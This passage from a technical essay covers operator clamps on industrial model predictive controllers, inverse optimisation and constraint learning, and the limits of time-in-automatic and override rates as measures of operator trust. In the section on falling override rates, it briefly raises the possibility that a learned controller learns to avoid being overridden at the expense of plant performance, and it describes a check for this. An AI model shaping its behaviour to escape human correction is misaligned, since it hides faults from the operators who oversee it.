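Many refineries run MPC in two stages, as Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, explain. An optimiser picks the cheapest steady operating point within the limits, and a second calculation plans the moves towards it. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the change in manipulated variable $i$, $q_i$ its cost per unit, and $k_{ij}$ its eventual effect on controlled variable $j$. The optimiser solves

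$$\min\sum_i q_i\,\Delta u_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta y_j=\sum_i k_{ij}\,\Delta u_i$$

while keeping every $\Delta u_i$ and $\Delta y_j$ inside its limits. Because everything is linear, the solution lies at a corner where several limits meet. A clamp can move that corner, and each needless clamp can cost the optimiser one degree of freedom. The optimiser may then have to adjust something else, for example by cutting the feed or using more steam.

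Suppose the tank's controller also decided how much water to draw from an upstream basin, and tried to treat as much as possible. Suppose too that the blowers impose the limit $60F+20D\le100$, where $F$ is the flow in thousands of cubic metres an hour and $D$ is the oxygen setpoint in mg/L. At a setpoint of 1.0 mg/L, the tank can treat 1.33 thousand cubic metres an hour. If an operator raises the oxygen floor to 1.5 mg/L, it can treat only 1.17 thousand, or 12.5% less. An operator on the next shift would see the controller cut the flow for no obvious reason and might conclude that it was faulty.

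Boder's refinery, where operators had tightened most of the limits, had reached roughly that stage. The plant was a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The reactor, the regenerator and several distillation units had separate controllers, all under one optimiser. Operators had kept the optimiser off for quite a while. Boder notes that operators sometimes cause the problem without realising it.

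Clamps are easy to lose track of in a large controller. The controller on the cracker at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 64 controlled variables and 44 manipulated or measured input variables. Elnawawi and colleagues cite work by Guerlain and others, which found that operators tighten limits because of instrument trouble or unusual local conditions. These problems may take days or weeks to clear, and by then people can forget to restore the limit.

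### Why operators narrow limits

Boder's reasons for operators turning advanced control off can explain clamps as well, and they call for different responses from the engineers.

| Cause | How it can arise | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | The designers overlooked it, or it became important later | Add the constraint |
| Wrong model | The plant now runs at a different feed rate, or faulty meters distorted the original tests | Test the plant again and correct the model |
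| Poor tuning | The controller gives the wrong variables priority, or moves some too fast | Change the weights |
| Lack of training | Someone missed the course or rarely works at the panel | Train them on shift and with a simulator |
| Preference | The operator likes running the unit by hand | Show them what the controller does better |

The case for learning a clamp as a limit is clear only when the operator is supplying a missing constraint. If the operator is instead compensating for a wrong model, the clamp may be sensible as temporary protection, but a controller that adopts it permanently will keep working around a fault that engineers could have fixed.

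Practitioners disagree about why operators usually clamp manipulated variables. In *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple*, Perry (2019) of Chevron Phillips Chemical writes that when operators do so to prevent poor control action, the usual cause is a design fault or a poor or missing model, not tuning. Boder puts more weight on the operators, who he thinks need good training and discipline to resist the temptation to clamp. Neither gives counts, and they could both be right, since Perry discusses only clamps that stop a bad move.

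### Inverse optimisation

Inverse optimisation reverses ordinary optimisation by starting with a choice and looking for a cost function that would make it the best one.

Suppose the tank's controller would run at 1.0 mg/L, and that each further mg/L adds 4 units an hour to its cost $J$, even after counting the ammonia it removes. An operator raises the lower limit to 1.5. Let $h(x)$ be whatever else the operator thinks a setpoint of $x$ costs the plant, which the controller's cost leaves out. If the operator chose 1.5 deliberately, then $J(1.5)+h(1.5)$ is no greater than $J(1.0)+h(1.0)$, and so

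$$h(1.0)-h(1.5)\ge J(1.5)-J(1.0)=4\times0.5=2$$

The clamp is therefore worth at least 2 units an hour to this operator whenever it binds, and might be worth 200. This lower bound assumes that the operator knows the cost. An operator who believes that air costs 1 unit per mg/L has shown only that the clamp is worth at least 0.5 units an hour. An operator who never sees the electricity bill may not have weighed the cost at all.

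A change of target can provide an upper bound too. Suppose the controller also accepted a target for ammonia, and the operator lowered it from 2.0 to 1.5 mg/L at a cost of 3 units an hour, but not to 1.0 mg/L, which would have cost another 8. Let $w$ be the value per hour that the operator implicitly places on reducing ammonia by 1 mg/L. The first reduction of 0.5 mg/L was worth at least 3 to the operator and the second was worth at most 8, so $w$ lies between 6 and 16.

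People aren't that consistent. On another night the same operator leaves the target at 2.0, although lowering it to 1.5 would have cost only 2 units, which implies that $w$ is at most 4. No price fits both nights, so the engineer has to allow for imperfect choices. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, do this by finding the weights $\hat c$ that solve

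$$\min_{\hat c,\,\epsilon\ge0}\;\sum_i\epsilon_i+\lambda\lVert\hat c\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat c^{\mathsf T}x_i-\hat c^{\mathsf T}\tilde x_i\le\epsilon_i$$

for every alternative $\tilde x_i$ that was possible when the person chose $x_i$. The slack $\epsilon_i$ is how much worse the recorded choice was than the best alternative, according to the weights. The term with $\lambda$ favours explanations that use few objectives, and a further condition can rule out setting all the weights to zero, which would make every choice equally good. In the example, leaving out the $\lambda$ term, the slack is $3-0.5w$ on the first night and $0.5w-2$ on the second for any $w$ between 4 and 6. The total is 1 throughout that range, so two nights of data don't determine the price.

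Dixit and colleagues applied the method to a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products in a fixed rotation. The planners decide how long to make each product before switching to the next. After interviewing one planner, the researchers listed seven possible objectives, including the cost of holding stock, penalties for too much or too little stock, irregular cycle lengths and gaps in production. In each of five random splits of 70 historical plans, they used 50 plans to fit the objectives' weights and 20 to test them. The algorithm fits weights to the recorded plans, searches for plans that would score better under those weights, adds them to the comparison and repeats.

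The weight on holding stock came out as zero, although this was the only objective with a directly known price. An expert planner confirmed that planners never calculate this cost. They keep stock within desired ranges and worry much more about having too little than too much. Dixit and colleagues asked the planner about 11 hypotheses drawn from the weights, and the planner accepted nine and rejected two.

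The first set of weights implied that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner said that, if anything, the opposite was true, and the estimate reversed once the weights could vary over the planning period. Planners also almost never idle the plant on purpose, but the model implied that they trade off production gaps against stock levels. The records contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain, and fitting them probably lowered the estimated penalty for gaps. A forgotten clamp could distort the tank's weights in the same way, by making operators seem indifferent to the price of electricity.

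This is good evidence that the method can find priorities worth discussing, but weaker evidence that its weights are right, because the confirmation came from one person's opinion of plans that several people had made. Planners also have more time to think than operators do in a storm. *Tuning of multivariable model predictive controllers through expert bandit feedback* (2020) applies a related idea to process control. It proposes estimating the cost function an expert has learned from experience, then using an algorithm to tune the controller to it.

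### Inverse reinforcement learning

An operator who adjusts a setpoint several times in a night responds each time to what the last change did. Inverse reinforcement learning can handle such sequences by looking for a reward that would explain all the moves together, as Mowbray and colleagues did with a simulated reactor. In their 2024 article on transfer learning, Lin and colleagues argue that this approach suits stored plant data better than plain imitation, since the reason for a move may carry over to conditions where the move itself would be wrong.

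Plant records complicate this by mixing several operating modes. The tank's operators might keep a high oxygen floor in winter and a low one in summer, and a single reward fitted to the whole year would describe neither. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a hidden variable $z$ for the mode. One network estimates $z$ from a recorded run. A second is the policy $\pi(u\mid x,z)$, which chooses an action $u$ in state $x$. A third contains the reward $r$ and scores how likely a move is to have come from the expert:

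$$D(x,u,z)=\frac{e^{r(x,u,z)}}{e^{r(x,u,z)}+\pi(u\mid x,z)}$$

Training teaches $D$ to distinguish the expert's moves from the policy's, and improves the policy until $D$ can no longer tell them apart. By then, $r$ should be a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. An additional term rewards runs that make the mode easy to recognise, so that $z$ doesn't become meaningless.

The test used a simulated bioreactor with two modes and 2,112 shuffled runs of 20 steps each. The method learned separate control patterns for the two modes, with final rewards slightly below the expert's. The expert was another reinforcement learning program that had already trained on the true reward. It had no unrecorded information and no habits, so the test doesn't show whether the method could recover an operator's goals. The method's theory guarantees recovery of the true reward, up to a constant, only if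 that reward depends on the state alone, but the bioreactor's reward also penalised abrupt changes in the inputs.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Operators may also follow a rule that no weighting of costs captures well, such as never letting the oxygen fall below 1.5 mg/L. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem as using records of experts' actions to infer the implicit constraints they follow. One sign of such a constraint is that nobody ever took an available action that would have scored better.

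Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this clue into a probability. Like Mowbray and colleagues, they assume that the probability of a run of actions $\xi$ grows exponentially with its reward $R(\xi)$. If a constraint $C$ forbids some runs, the probability of the recorded set $\mathcal D$ is

$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal D}\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

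provided that every recorded run obeys $C$, and zero otherwise. $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R}$ over all the runs that remain allowed. The best constraint therefore forbids as many attractive runs as possible without forbidding anything that people did.

Suppose the tank's operators choose between 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 mg/L during takeovers, that these cost 4, 6 and 8 units an hour, and that the reward is minus half the cost. Without a hidden limit, they would choose 1.0 in 67% of cases, 1.5 in 24% and 2.0 in 9%. If they never choose 1.0 in ten independent takeovers, assuming a rule against it makes each recorded choice about three times as likely, and all ten together about 57,000 times as likely. But a single takeover at 1.0 would reduce the rule's probability to zero, even if a technician had entered the value for a test. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if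 every demonstration respects it.

The calculation also needs a realistic estimate of what people would do without the limit. In one of their tests, Scobee and Sastry first learned how people walk across an empty space, then inferred the position of an obstacle from the paths that avoided it. For this baseline, a plant could use its records from before a suspected rule took effect. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to systems with random disturbances and estimates the expert's risk tolerance along with the constraint. This is relevant to the tank because an operator who avoids 1.0 mg/L may accept the level itself but not the risk of being there when a storm raises the load.

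Constraint inference tends to forbid too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, warn that it often ends up prohibiting everything the expert didn't do. Their method alternates between two problems, shown here for a single task:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\,\big[J(\pi^*,c)-J(\pi_H,c)\big],\qquad\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi J(\pi,r)\;\text{ subject to }\;J(\pi,\hat c)\le\delta$$

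$J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, $\pi_H$ is the expert's policy, and $\delta$ is the amount of violation allowed. The algorithm trains a policy $\pi^*$ to maximize reward $r$ under the current constraint, updates the constraint to forbid what this policy does and the expert doesn't, and trains again. If the tank's operators only type 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5, and the policy tends to choose 1.8, the algorithm may forbid 1.8 as well.

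Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by using demonstrations of different tasks that share the same safety limits. For the tank, this would mean using records from nights when electricity is cheap and evenings when it is expensive, and from light and heavy loads. If operators avoid 1.0 mg/L in all of them, they are more likely to be respecting a real limit.

Even a well-identified constraint may not be the one the operator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those in which it has already happened. A careful driver who wants to avoid hitting a tree must also avoid every position and speed from which a collision is unavoidable, so the driving records look the same whichever of the two rules the driver was following.

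The real limit at the tank is the permit's 4.0 mg/L of ammonia. Suppose the worst storms add 9.6 mg/L an hour for two hours, while the bacteria can remove at most 8.6 mg/L an hour. Ammonia then rises by 2.0 mg/L, so operators must keep it below 2.0 before such a storm begins, and the algorithm would learn 2.0 as the limit. In cold weather, the bacteria might remove only 8.1 mg/L an hour. Ammonia would then rise by 3.0 mg/L, and the learned limit would be unsafe. In warm weather, if they could remove 9.1 mg/L an hour, ammonia could safely be at 3.0 mg/L when the storm begins, and the learned limit would be needlessly strict. Engineers should therefore relearn or recalculate such a limit when the season or the equipment changes.

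A record of both the proposed and the executed action helps identify the limit behind an override, but may not be enough. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026), on inferring constraints from how a safety filter changes a controller's commands, notes that several constraints can explain the same change. One of its conditions for recovering the right constraint is that the constraint is altering the command, so an operator's clamp is informative only in the hours when it binds.

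### Four explanations for one clamp

Suppose the engineers find the floor of 1.5 mg/L after 90 days. Operators may have set it because they noticed that the sludge settles badly when oxygen stays low. The oxygen probe may read 0.5 mg/L too high, so that the controller's 1.0 was really 0.5 and the floor gives the tank the intended 1.0. Someone may distrust the controller in general and want a margin. Or an operator may have set the floor for a storm and forgotten it.

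All four explanations produce the same row in the table of limits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty is a general one. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi$ and contains all the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner such that

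$$p(R)=\pi$$

The floor is consistent with a competent operator who cares about sludge, one who wants to save electricity but never remembers to release clamps, or even one who wants to ruin the sludge but consistently fails. More observations can't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since one of the simplest is that the operator wants nothing and just behaves this way.

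Engineers get around this by assuming things they can't infer from behaviour alone, such as that operators don't want to ruin the sludge and usually give honest answers. They can also collect evidence about the plant.

| Explanation | Checks that would support it | What to do with the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Sludge settles badly | Several shifts re-enter the floor when it lapses; laboratory tests show poor settling after low-oxygen periods | Make it a limit, with the conditions in which it applies |
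| Probe reads high | A calibrated hand-held meter disagrees with the probe; operators release the floor after a repair | Repair the probe, then release it |
| Distrust | One shift sets the floor and others remove it; the same person also clamps unrelated variables | Check the model, then talk to the operator |
| Forgotten after a storm | Someone set it during a storm and nobody has touched it since | Release it |

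The sludge explanation needs a laboratory test because extra air could have the opposite effect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory lists poor settling among the effects of too much air.

Comparisons between shifts are hard to interpret because a shift that inherits the floor and leaves it alone may agree with it or may not know it exists. A more informative test is to restore the normal limit in calm weather, tell every shift, and see who puts the floor back.

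Knowing when an operator entered the floor can considerably narrow down the possible reasons for it. Suppose the engineers start by giving each of the four explanations a 25% chance, then find that someone entered the floor during a storm. A forgotten storm clamp would always have been entered during a storm. A floor set because of sludge or the probe would have only a 10% chance of that timing, because storms make up 10% of hours, and one set out of distrust might have a 30% chance. Bayes' rule then gives a 67% chance that the operator forgot to remove the clamp, 20% for distrust, and just under 7% each for sludge and the probe.

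The clamp costs 2 units for every hour in which it binds. If it binds in 30% of hours, as in the earlier 90-day example, it costs 1,296 units over 90 days. Suppose that, if the sludge explanation is true, releasing the floor would certainly cause a settling failure costing 5,000 units. The expected loss from releasing it is then about 333 units, less than the cost of keeping it, so the engineers should release it once they have checked the probe. Keeping it would be better if the chance of a real sludge problem were above 26%.

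Asking the operators might make most of this calculation unnecessary. They forget things and sometimes give a more respectable reason than the true one, but they can also mention a cause that no algorithm was set up to consider, such as sludge or a faulty probe. Boder advises engineers to ask several shift operators during the design which variables they move by hand, which constraints they watch and what they do to relieve them. For questions that remain, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that looks for the demonstrations most useful for learning a constraint. Engineers could do something similar on a simulator by showing operators a cold night at 1.2 mg/L instead of another storm in which everyone would choose 2.5.

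### Should engineers lock the limits?

A plant can avoid misleading clamps by locking all but the essential limits, as a few of the sites Boder describes have done. The case for locking is that operators can't gradually tighten the controller's limits until it can do little. If they switch it off instead, engineers have to deal with the problem properly, whereas a clamp can hide it for months. But locking also restricts good operators, who may know about a constraint that the designers missed. Perry, under the heading that the customer is always right, treats low use of a controller as a sign that operators don't find it useful.

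Locking can also increase costs. An operator who can't set the tank's floor to 1.5 mg/L may take over and hold 2.0 instead, which raises the extra cost from 2 units an hour to 4. Even if the clamp was unnecessary, locking saves money only if fewer than half of the operators who would have clamped take over instead. Locking also makes the record less specific, because the log contains the takeover but not the variable or level that bothered the operator.

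There seems to be no published comparison of the two policies, so engineers have to choose from experience. The argument for leaving limits open is stronger for a learned controller, because its data cover only part of the plant's behaviour and operators are likely to know of constraints that the data don't contain. Engineers can still lock the few limits that protect equipment or people, so that operators can tighten them but not loosen them.

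To catch forgotten clamps, the software could ask for a reason when an operator changes a limit, and ask again at the start of each shift whether the clamp is still needed, so that each renewal is a fresh decision. The clamp shouldn't expire automatically, because it might do so during a storm. Perry suggests initialising operators' limits according to the type of feed, and the software could similarly offer the tank's normal dry-weather limits once a storm has passed. Elnawawi and colleagues also describe a patented method for showing operators which limits to relax so that the optimiser can reach its proper targets.

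### When a habit becomes a rule

An inferred limit can be harder to remove than the clamp it came from. While the floor of 1.5 mg/L is in force, the controller can't run any lower, so its new data contain no lower setpoints. A constraint-learning algorithm trained on those data will infer a limit at 1.5. If someone later releases the clamp, the controller will still stay above 1.5 and never collect the data that could show the limit is unnecessary. A needless floor that wastes 2 units an hour in 30% of hours would waste about 5,300 units a year, and operators would no longer find a clamp in the table of limits.

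To prevent this, engineers should count the absence of low setpoints as evidence only in hours when low setpoints were possible, so they need the table of limits at every step as well as the setpoints. They should also consider more than one explanation. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) estimates a probability distribution over candidate constraints instead of settling on one. If the result were a 60% chance of a floor at 1.5 mg/L and a 40% chance of one at 1.2 mg/L, the engineers would know that 1.3 mg/L was worth testing.

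A limit that passes these checks can go into the controller with its reason, the conditions in which it applies and a review date. Engineers can test a doubtful limit by lowering the floor by 0.1 mg/L at a time in dry weather, with a checked probe and regular settling tests. Each step should last long enough for the sludge to respond, which may take weeks, so a first night without problems at 1.4 mg/L is little evidence that the lower floor is safe.

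## Time in automatic and override rate as measures of trust

The tank's learned controller was on for 87.5% of the record. That figure depends partly on how much the operators trust the controller, but also on the weather, how long operators take to switch back, and whether anyone has clamped the limits. This makes it an imperfect measure of trust, and the number of overrides per hour has similar problems.

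### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case leaving the controller on. Trustworthiness is what the controller can do. The plant historian records reliance, but trust has to be inferred or assessed by asking operators, and trustworthiness has to be assessed by testing the controller.

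Operators who trust a controller beyond its abilities tend to misuse it by leaving it on where it works badly, while those who trust it too little tend towards disuse, rejecting a controller that would have done better than they did. (Lee and See take both terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997).) So more time in automatic isn't always better. If the controller runs the tank better than the operators in all dry weather and worse in every storm, the ideal time in automatic for the 1,000-hour record is 90%. Operators who left it on for 98% of the hours would seem to trust it more but would run the tank worse.

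Trust should also vary with what the controller can do, a property that Lee and See call resolution. An operator who rates their trust in the controller at 70 out of 100 in all weather has poor resolution, even if 70 is about right on average.

Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Reliance also depends on workload, the effort of switching the controller on, and the operator's confidence in running the process by hand. An operator dealing with four alarms may leave on a controller they distrust because they have no time to take over.

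### The pasteuriser experiments

Much of the evidence from process control comes from a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. In one version, participants try to bring the milk to between 70 and 85 °C by adjusting its flow and the heating. Milk that is too cool is recirculated, and milk that is too hot is wasted. The pump can run in manual or automatic mode.

For *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee ran four experiments on a plant of this kind with three automatic controllers. He and Neville Moray published some of this research in 1992 and 1994. In the first experiment, faults affected trust gradually over several trials. According to Lee and See, trust falls after a temporary fault and then recovers, but with a permanent fault it falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

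They describe the effect of a fault as roughly exponential. If $D_0$ is the initial loss of trust and $\tau$ sets how fast it fades, the loss remaining after time $t$ is

$$D(t)=D_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Suppose a fault lowers trust in the tank's controller by 40 points out of 100, and $\tau$ is three shifts. Trust would still be 15 points down after three shifts and 5 after six. If engineers fix the fault on Monday, some of Tuesday's takeovers will still be a response to the fault.

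Recovery may also be incomplete. Lee and See suggest this is partly because operators who have switched to manual can't watch the automatic controller work. Censoring therefore affects operators as well as engineers.

The second experiment added self-confidence. Operators tended to choose manual control when they had high confidence in their own skill and little trust in the controller, and automatic control when the reverse was true. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the controllers. A third experiment with different faults produced similar results, and the individual biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

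Time in automatic can change while trust stays the same. Suppose an operator's trust in a tank's controller is 70 before and after a course on manual running, but the course raises their self-confidence from 60 to 80. They will probably take over more often. Operators whose manual skills have faded may take over less often, which will look like growing trust.

Operators switch to manual control more readily than to automatic. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Some of the time operators spend in manual is therefore evidence of persistence with manual control more than distrust of the automation.

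In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray varied how accurately the pump followed its commands and how accurately the display reported its flow. According to Lee and See's summary, the controller's worst behaviour influenced trust the most, and a small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one. A fault in one controller didn't reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A single uptime figure for a whole plant can therefore hide operators' distrust of a particular controller.

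A replication did not reproduce Muir and Moray's finding that trust depended first on faith in the machine's future behaviour, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) repeated the experiment with 12 male students, nine of whom produced usable data. Each student operated each of nine versions of the plant four times. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a later paper on this replication as a failure to reproduce the original.

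The link between trust and use reappeared, but it was modest. Trust had a correlation of −0.48 with the number of manual pump adjustments and 0.31 with time in automatic, so trust alone accounted for about 10% of the variation in time in automatic. This estimate is uncertain because the 324 runs came from only nine people.

Another of Jieun Lee's results is a bigger problem for using time in automatic to measure trust. When the pump's display had a random error, average trust fell from 83 to 75 out of 100. Average time in automatic was 65.4% with the accurate display and 63.4% with the faulty one, and Lee found no reliable effect of the display alone. Three of the nine participants ran the pump by hand throughout and another three used only automatic mode, so for those six, time in automatic did not change when trust did.

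### What industry has counted

The published figures for industrial plants concern ordinary loops and MPC, not learned controllers, and their definitions vary.

| Date | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | PID loops run in manual instead of their designated automatic mode (Ender) | Over 30% |
| About 2000 | PID loops in manual or stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the data (Desborough and Miller) | 36% |
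| About 2000 | MPC controllers out of use (Desborough and Miller) | Up to 30% |
| Reported in 2006 | Average uptime of advanced controllers, Shell survey | 86% |
| Reported in 2006 | Average uptime of controllers in ethylene plants, Solomon study | 77% |
| 2020 | PID loops outside their normal mode most of the time (Nash) | 14% |

The largest of these counts, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* by Desborough and Miller of the control supplier Honeywell, covers 26,000 PID loops from many industries. Their "open loop" category includes loops in automatic whose valve was stuck fully open or closed, so the 36% includes loops that operators had not switched to manual. Elsewhere they put the share of open loops at almost 30% and attribute it to operators' interventions. They also note that some loops should be in manual, such as a bypass that operators use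 only at startup.

The two uptime averages come from Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006), which reports them secondhand without defining uptime. An average of 86% could mean that every controller was on 86% of the time, or that six out of seven were always on and the seventh was never on.

*Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020) uses data from 116 plants that had bought monitoring software from Nash's company. A further 5% of their loops were occasionally outside their normal mode. Nash compares the 14% with David Ender's 1993 claim and concludes that industry has improved considerably. That may be true, but plants that pay to monitor their loops probably look after them better than most, and Nash describes Ender's figure as anecdotal.

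Concluding that manual operation fell from 36% to 14% between 2000 and 2020 would be even less justified, because a loop that spends 40% of its time in manual would count towards the first figure but not the second.

### Correcting for weather, clamps and downtime

Nash calls measures such as the percentage of time in normal mode indisputable. The arithmetic may be, but what the result says about operators is not. If $p_k$ is the share of hours with weather $k$, and $a_k$ is the share of those hours in which operators leave the controller on, then time in automatic is

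$$A=\sum_k p_k\,a_k$$

At the tank, operators leave the controller on in 95% of dry hours and 20% of storm hours. If storms occur in 10% of hours, $A=0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.20=87.5\%$. In a calmer year, with storms in 2% of hours, $A=0.98\times0.95+0.02\times0.20=93.5\%$. $A$ rises by six percentage points although the operators trust the controller no more than before.

The weather can also hide a real decline. Suppose that in the calmer year operators leave the controller on in only 90% of dry hours. Time in automatic is then 88.6%, which is still higher than the 87.5% of the stormier year. The usual correction is to apply the same weather mix $p_k^*$ to every period:

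$$A^*=\sum_k p_k^*\,a_k$$

With 10% storms as the standard, the calmer year scores $0.90\times0.90+0.10\times0.20=83\%$, and the decline shows up. The same correction makes comparisons between shifts or plants fairer. But it works poorly when a condition is rare, because one operator's habits in two or three storms could determine $a_k$.

Time in automatic needs a different correction when operators clamp a controller. The Oil & Gas Journal article *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008), by two employees of a monitoring software company, describes controllers that are on but can do little because operators have tightened critical limits. It recommends measuring "effective utilization", which depends on how many variables the controller is still free to move. In addition to the MPC controllers that were out of use, Desborough and Miller estimate that operators had clamped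 a similar number so tightly that they had no real effect.

For the tank, let $\kappa_t$ be 1 when an operator has clamped the controller's limits and 0 otherwise. The share of hours in which the controller is both on and unclamped is

$$A_{\text{free}}=\frac1N\sum_t(1-m_t)(1-\kappa_t)$$

If operators clamp the limits in 40% of automatic hours, the controller runs in automatic with unclamped limits for $0.875\times0.60=52.5\%$ of all hours. In the other 47.5%, an operator has either taken over or restricted what the controller can do.

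That is a strict way to count, because a clamp may leave the controller much of its range. Raising the minimum oxygen setpoint from 0.8 to 1.5 mg/L leaves 68% of the original range. If each clamped hour counts as 0.68 of a free one, the result is 76%. If the clamp changes the controller's choice in only 30% of clamped hours, that choice is applied in 77% of all hours. All three figures are defensible, so a report should explain which one it uses. The last is the most informative for this purpose, but engineers have to recompute the controller's proposals to get it.

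The 2008 *Oil & Gas Journal* article advises taking the availability of the process unit into account, which here means dividing by the hours in which the tank was running. If the tank was out of service for 100 hours, dividing the 875 automatic hours by the 1,100 running hours gives 79.5%.

### The override rate

The usual alternative is to count how often operators step in. With $n$ takeovers in $H$ hours of automatic running, the takeover rate is

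$$R=\frac{n}{H}$$

Suppose the tank's 125 manual hours consist of 45 one-hour takeovers in dry weather and ten eight-hour takeovers in storms. The override rate is then 55 takeovers in 875 automatic hours, or 6.3 per 100 hours. It is 5.3 in dry weather and 50 in storms, so this measure needs the same weather correction.

The override rate doesn't measure how long each takeover lasts. If operators took an average of three hours to switch back instead of 2.3, the same 55 takeovers would fill 165 hours. Time in automatic would fall from 87.5% to 83.5%, while the rate would rise only from 6.3 to 6.6. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that an operator who turns off an MPC may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Engineers who track both measures can tell whether operators are doubting the controller more often or taking longer to switch back to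 automatic.

Dividing the number of takeovers by hours in automatic is also important, because operators can't take over from a controller they never switch on. A monthly count would make an unused controller look perfect.

### Why the override rate might fall

Suppose the tank's override rate, corrected for weather, falls by half over a year. The controller may have improved, operators may have stopped watching it closely, managers may have discouraged takeovers, or the controller may have learned to avoid being overridden.

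The earlier example of 10,000 dry hours shows how similar these can look. The controller was at fault in 2% of those hours, and operators overrode it in 80% of the faulty hours and 3.5% of the sound ones. The table changes one thing in the example at a time.

| What changed | Hours with a fault | Overrides | Faults missed | Overrides with a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 503 | 40 | 32% |
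| Engineers remove nine faults in ten | 20 | 365 | 4 | 4% |
| Operators watch half as closely | 200 | 252 | 120 | 32% |
| Operators under pressure wait until they are surer | 200 | 247 | 80 | 49% |

For the last row, the operators override in 60% of faulty hours and 1.3% of sound ones.

Fixing every fault in the controller would reduce overrides by only 30%, to 350, because most of the original overrides were false alarms. If overrides fall by half, the operators' behaviour has probably changed too. That change might be good. They may have learned to recognise moves that look odd but are correct, and so raise fewer false alarms while still catching 80% of the faults.

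Reviewing a sample of overrides would help engineers identify some of these cases. If very few of the overrides involved a real fault, the controller has probably improved. If the share that did has risen, operators are being more selective, and engineers need to find out whether the reason is better judgment or fear of criticism. But a review can't detect operators paying less attention, because in that case the share stays at 32%.

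Drills can detect inattention. If engineers introduce 20 faults on a simulator, attentive operators should catch about 16 and inattentive ones about eight. The simulator has to include the operators' other work. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who had several tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, while people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Highly experienced pilots did no better. In one of these studies, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved people's detection of later failures.

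Plants could also record how often operators look at the controller's screens. In the last of John Lee's four experiments, operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it, so a drop in checking may indicate growing trust. Lee and See note that such a drop isn't necessarily complacency, because checking takes time and a controller that rarely fails needs less of it.

When managers press operators to take over less often, other entries in the log often change too. Clamps and manual setpoint changes may increase as takeovers decline, or operators may stop taking over for probe cleaning because the technician now comes less often. If takeovers dropped in the week that managers announced a target, but faults did not, the target is the likely cause.

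To check for learned avoidance, engineers can run the current policy and a saved earlier version on the same recorded plant conditions. If the current policy sets oxygen higher in conditions where operators used to take over, and neither laboratory samples nor a second probe showed any harm there, it may have learned to prevent overrides in a way that makes the plant perform worse.

None of these checks measures trust itself. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the operators. In the pasteuriser studies, participants marked their trust on a line from "not at all" to "extremely high". Operators at the tank could rate their trust in the controller in dry weather and during storms, and their confidence in running the tank by hand. Repeating these three ratings every few months would show whether a change in reliance came from trust or from self-confidence. The answers should be anonymous,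 especially if managers are also watching the override rate.

### When the figure becomes a target

Companies use these figures to judge plants. Forbes and colleagues show an example corporate chart that compares plants' use of advanced control with a target. According to the 2006 *Oil & Gas Journal* article, the two criteria that companies most commonly use to decide whether a controller needs maintenance are the share of time it is on and operators' feedback. The article calls both good measures but warns against relying on them alone.

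Suppose the tank's manager sets a target of 95% time in automatic. The operators could meet it without giving up any control. In storms, instead of taking over and entering 2.6 mg/L, they could leave the controller on and set both its lower and upper limits to 2.6. The 80 storm hours would count as automatic, raising time in automatic from 87.5% to 95.5%. But the controller would still be able to adjust the value in only 875 hours, and the log would contain no storm takeovers.

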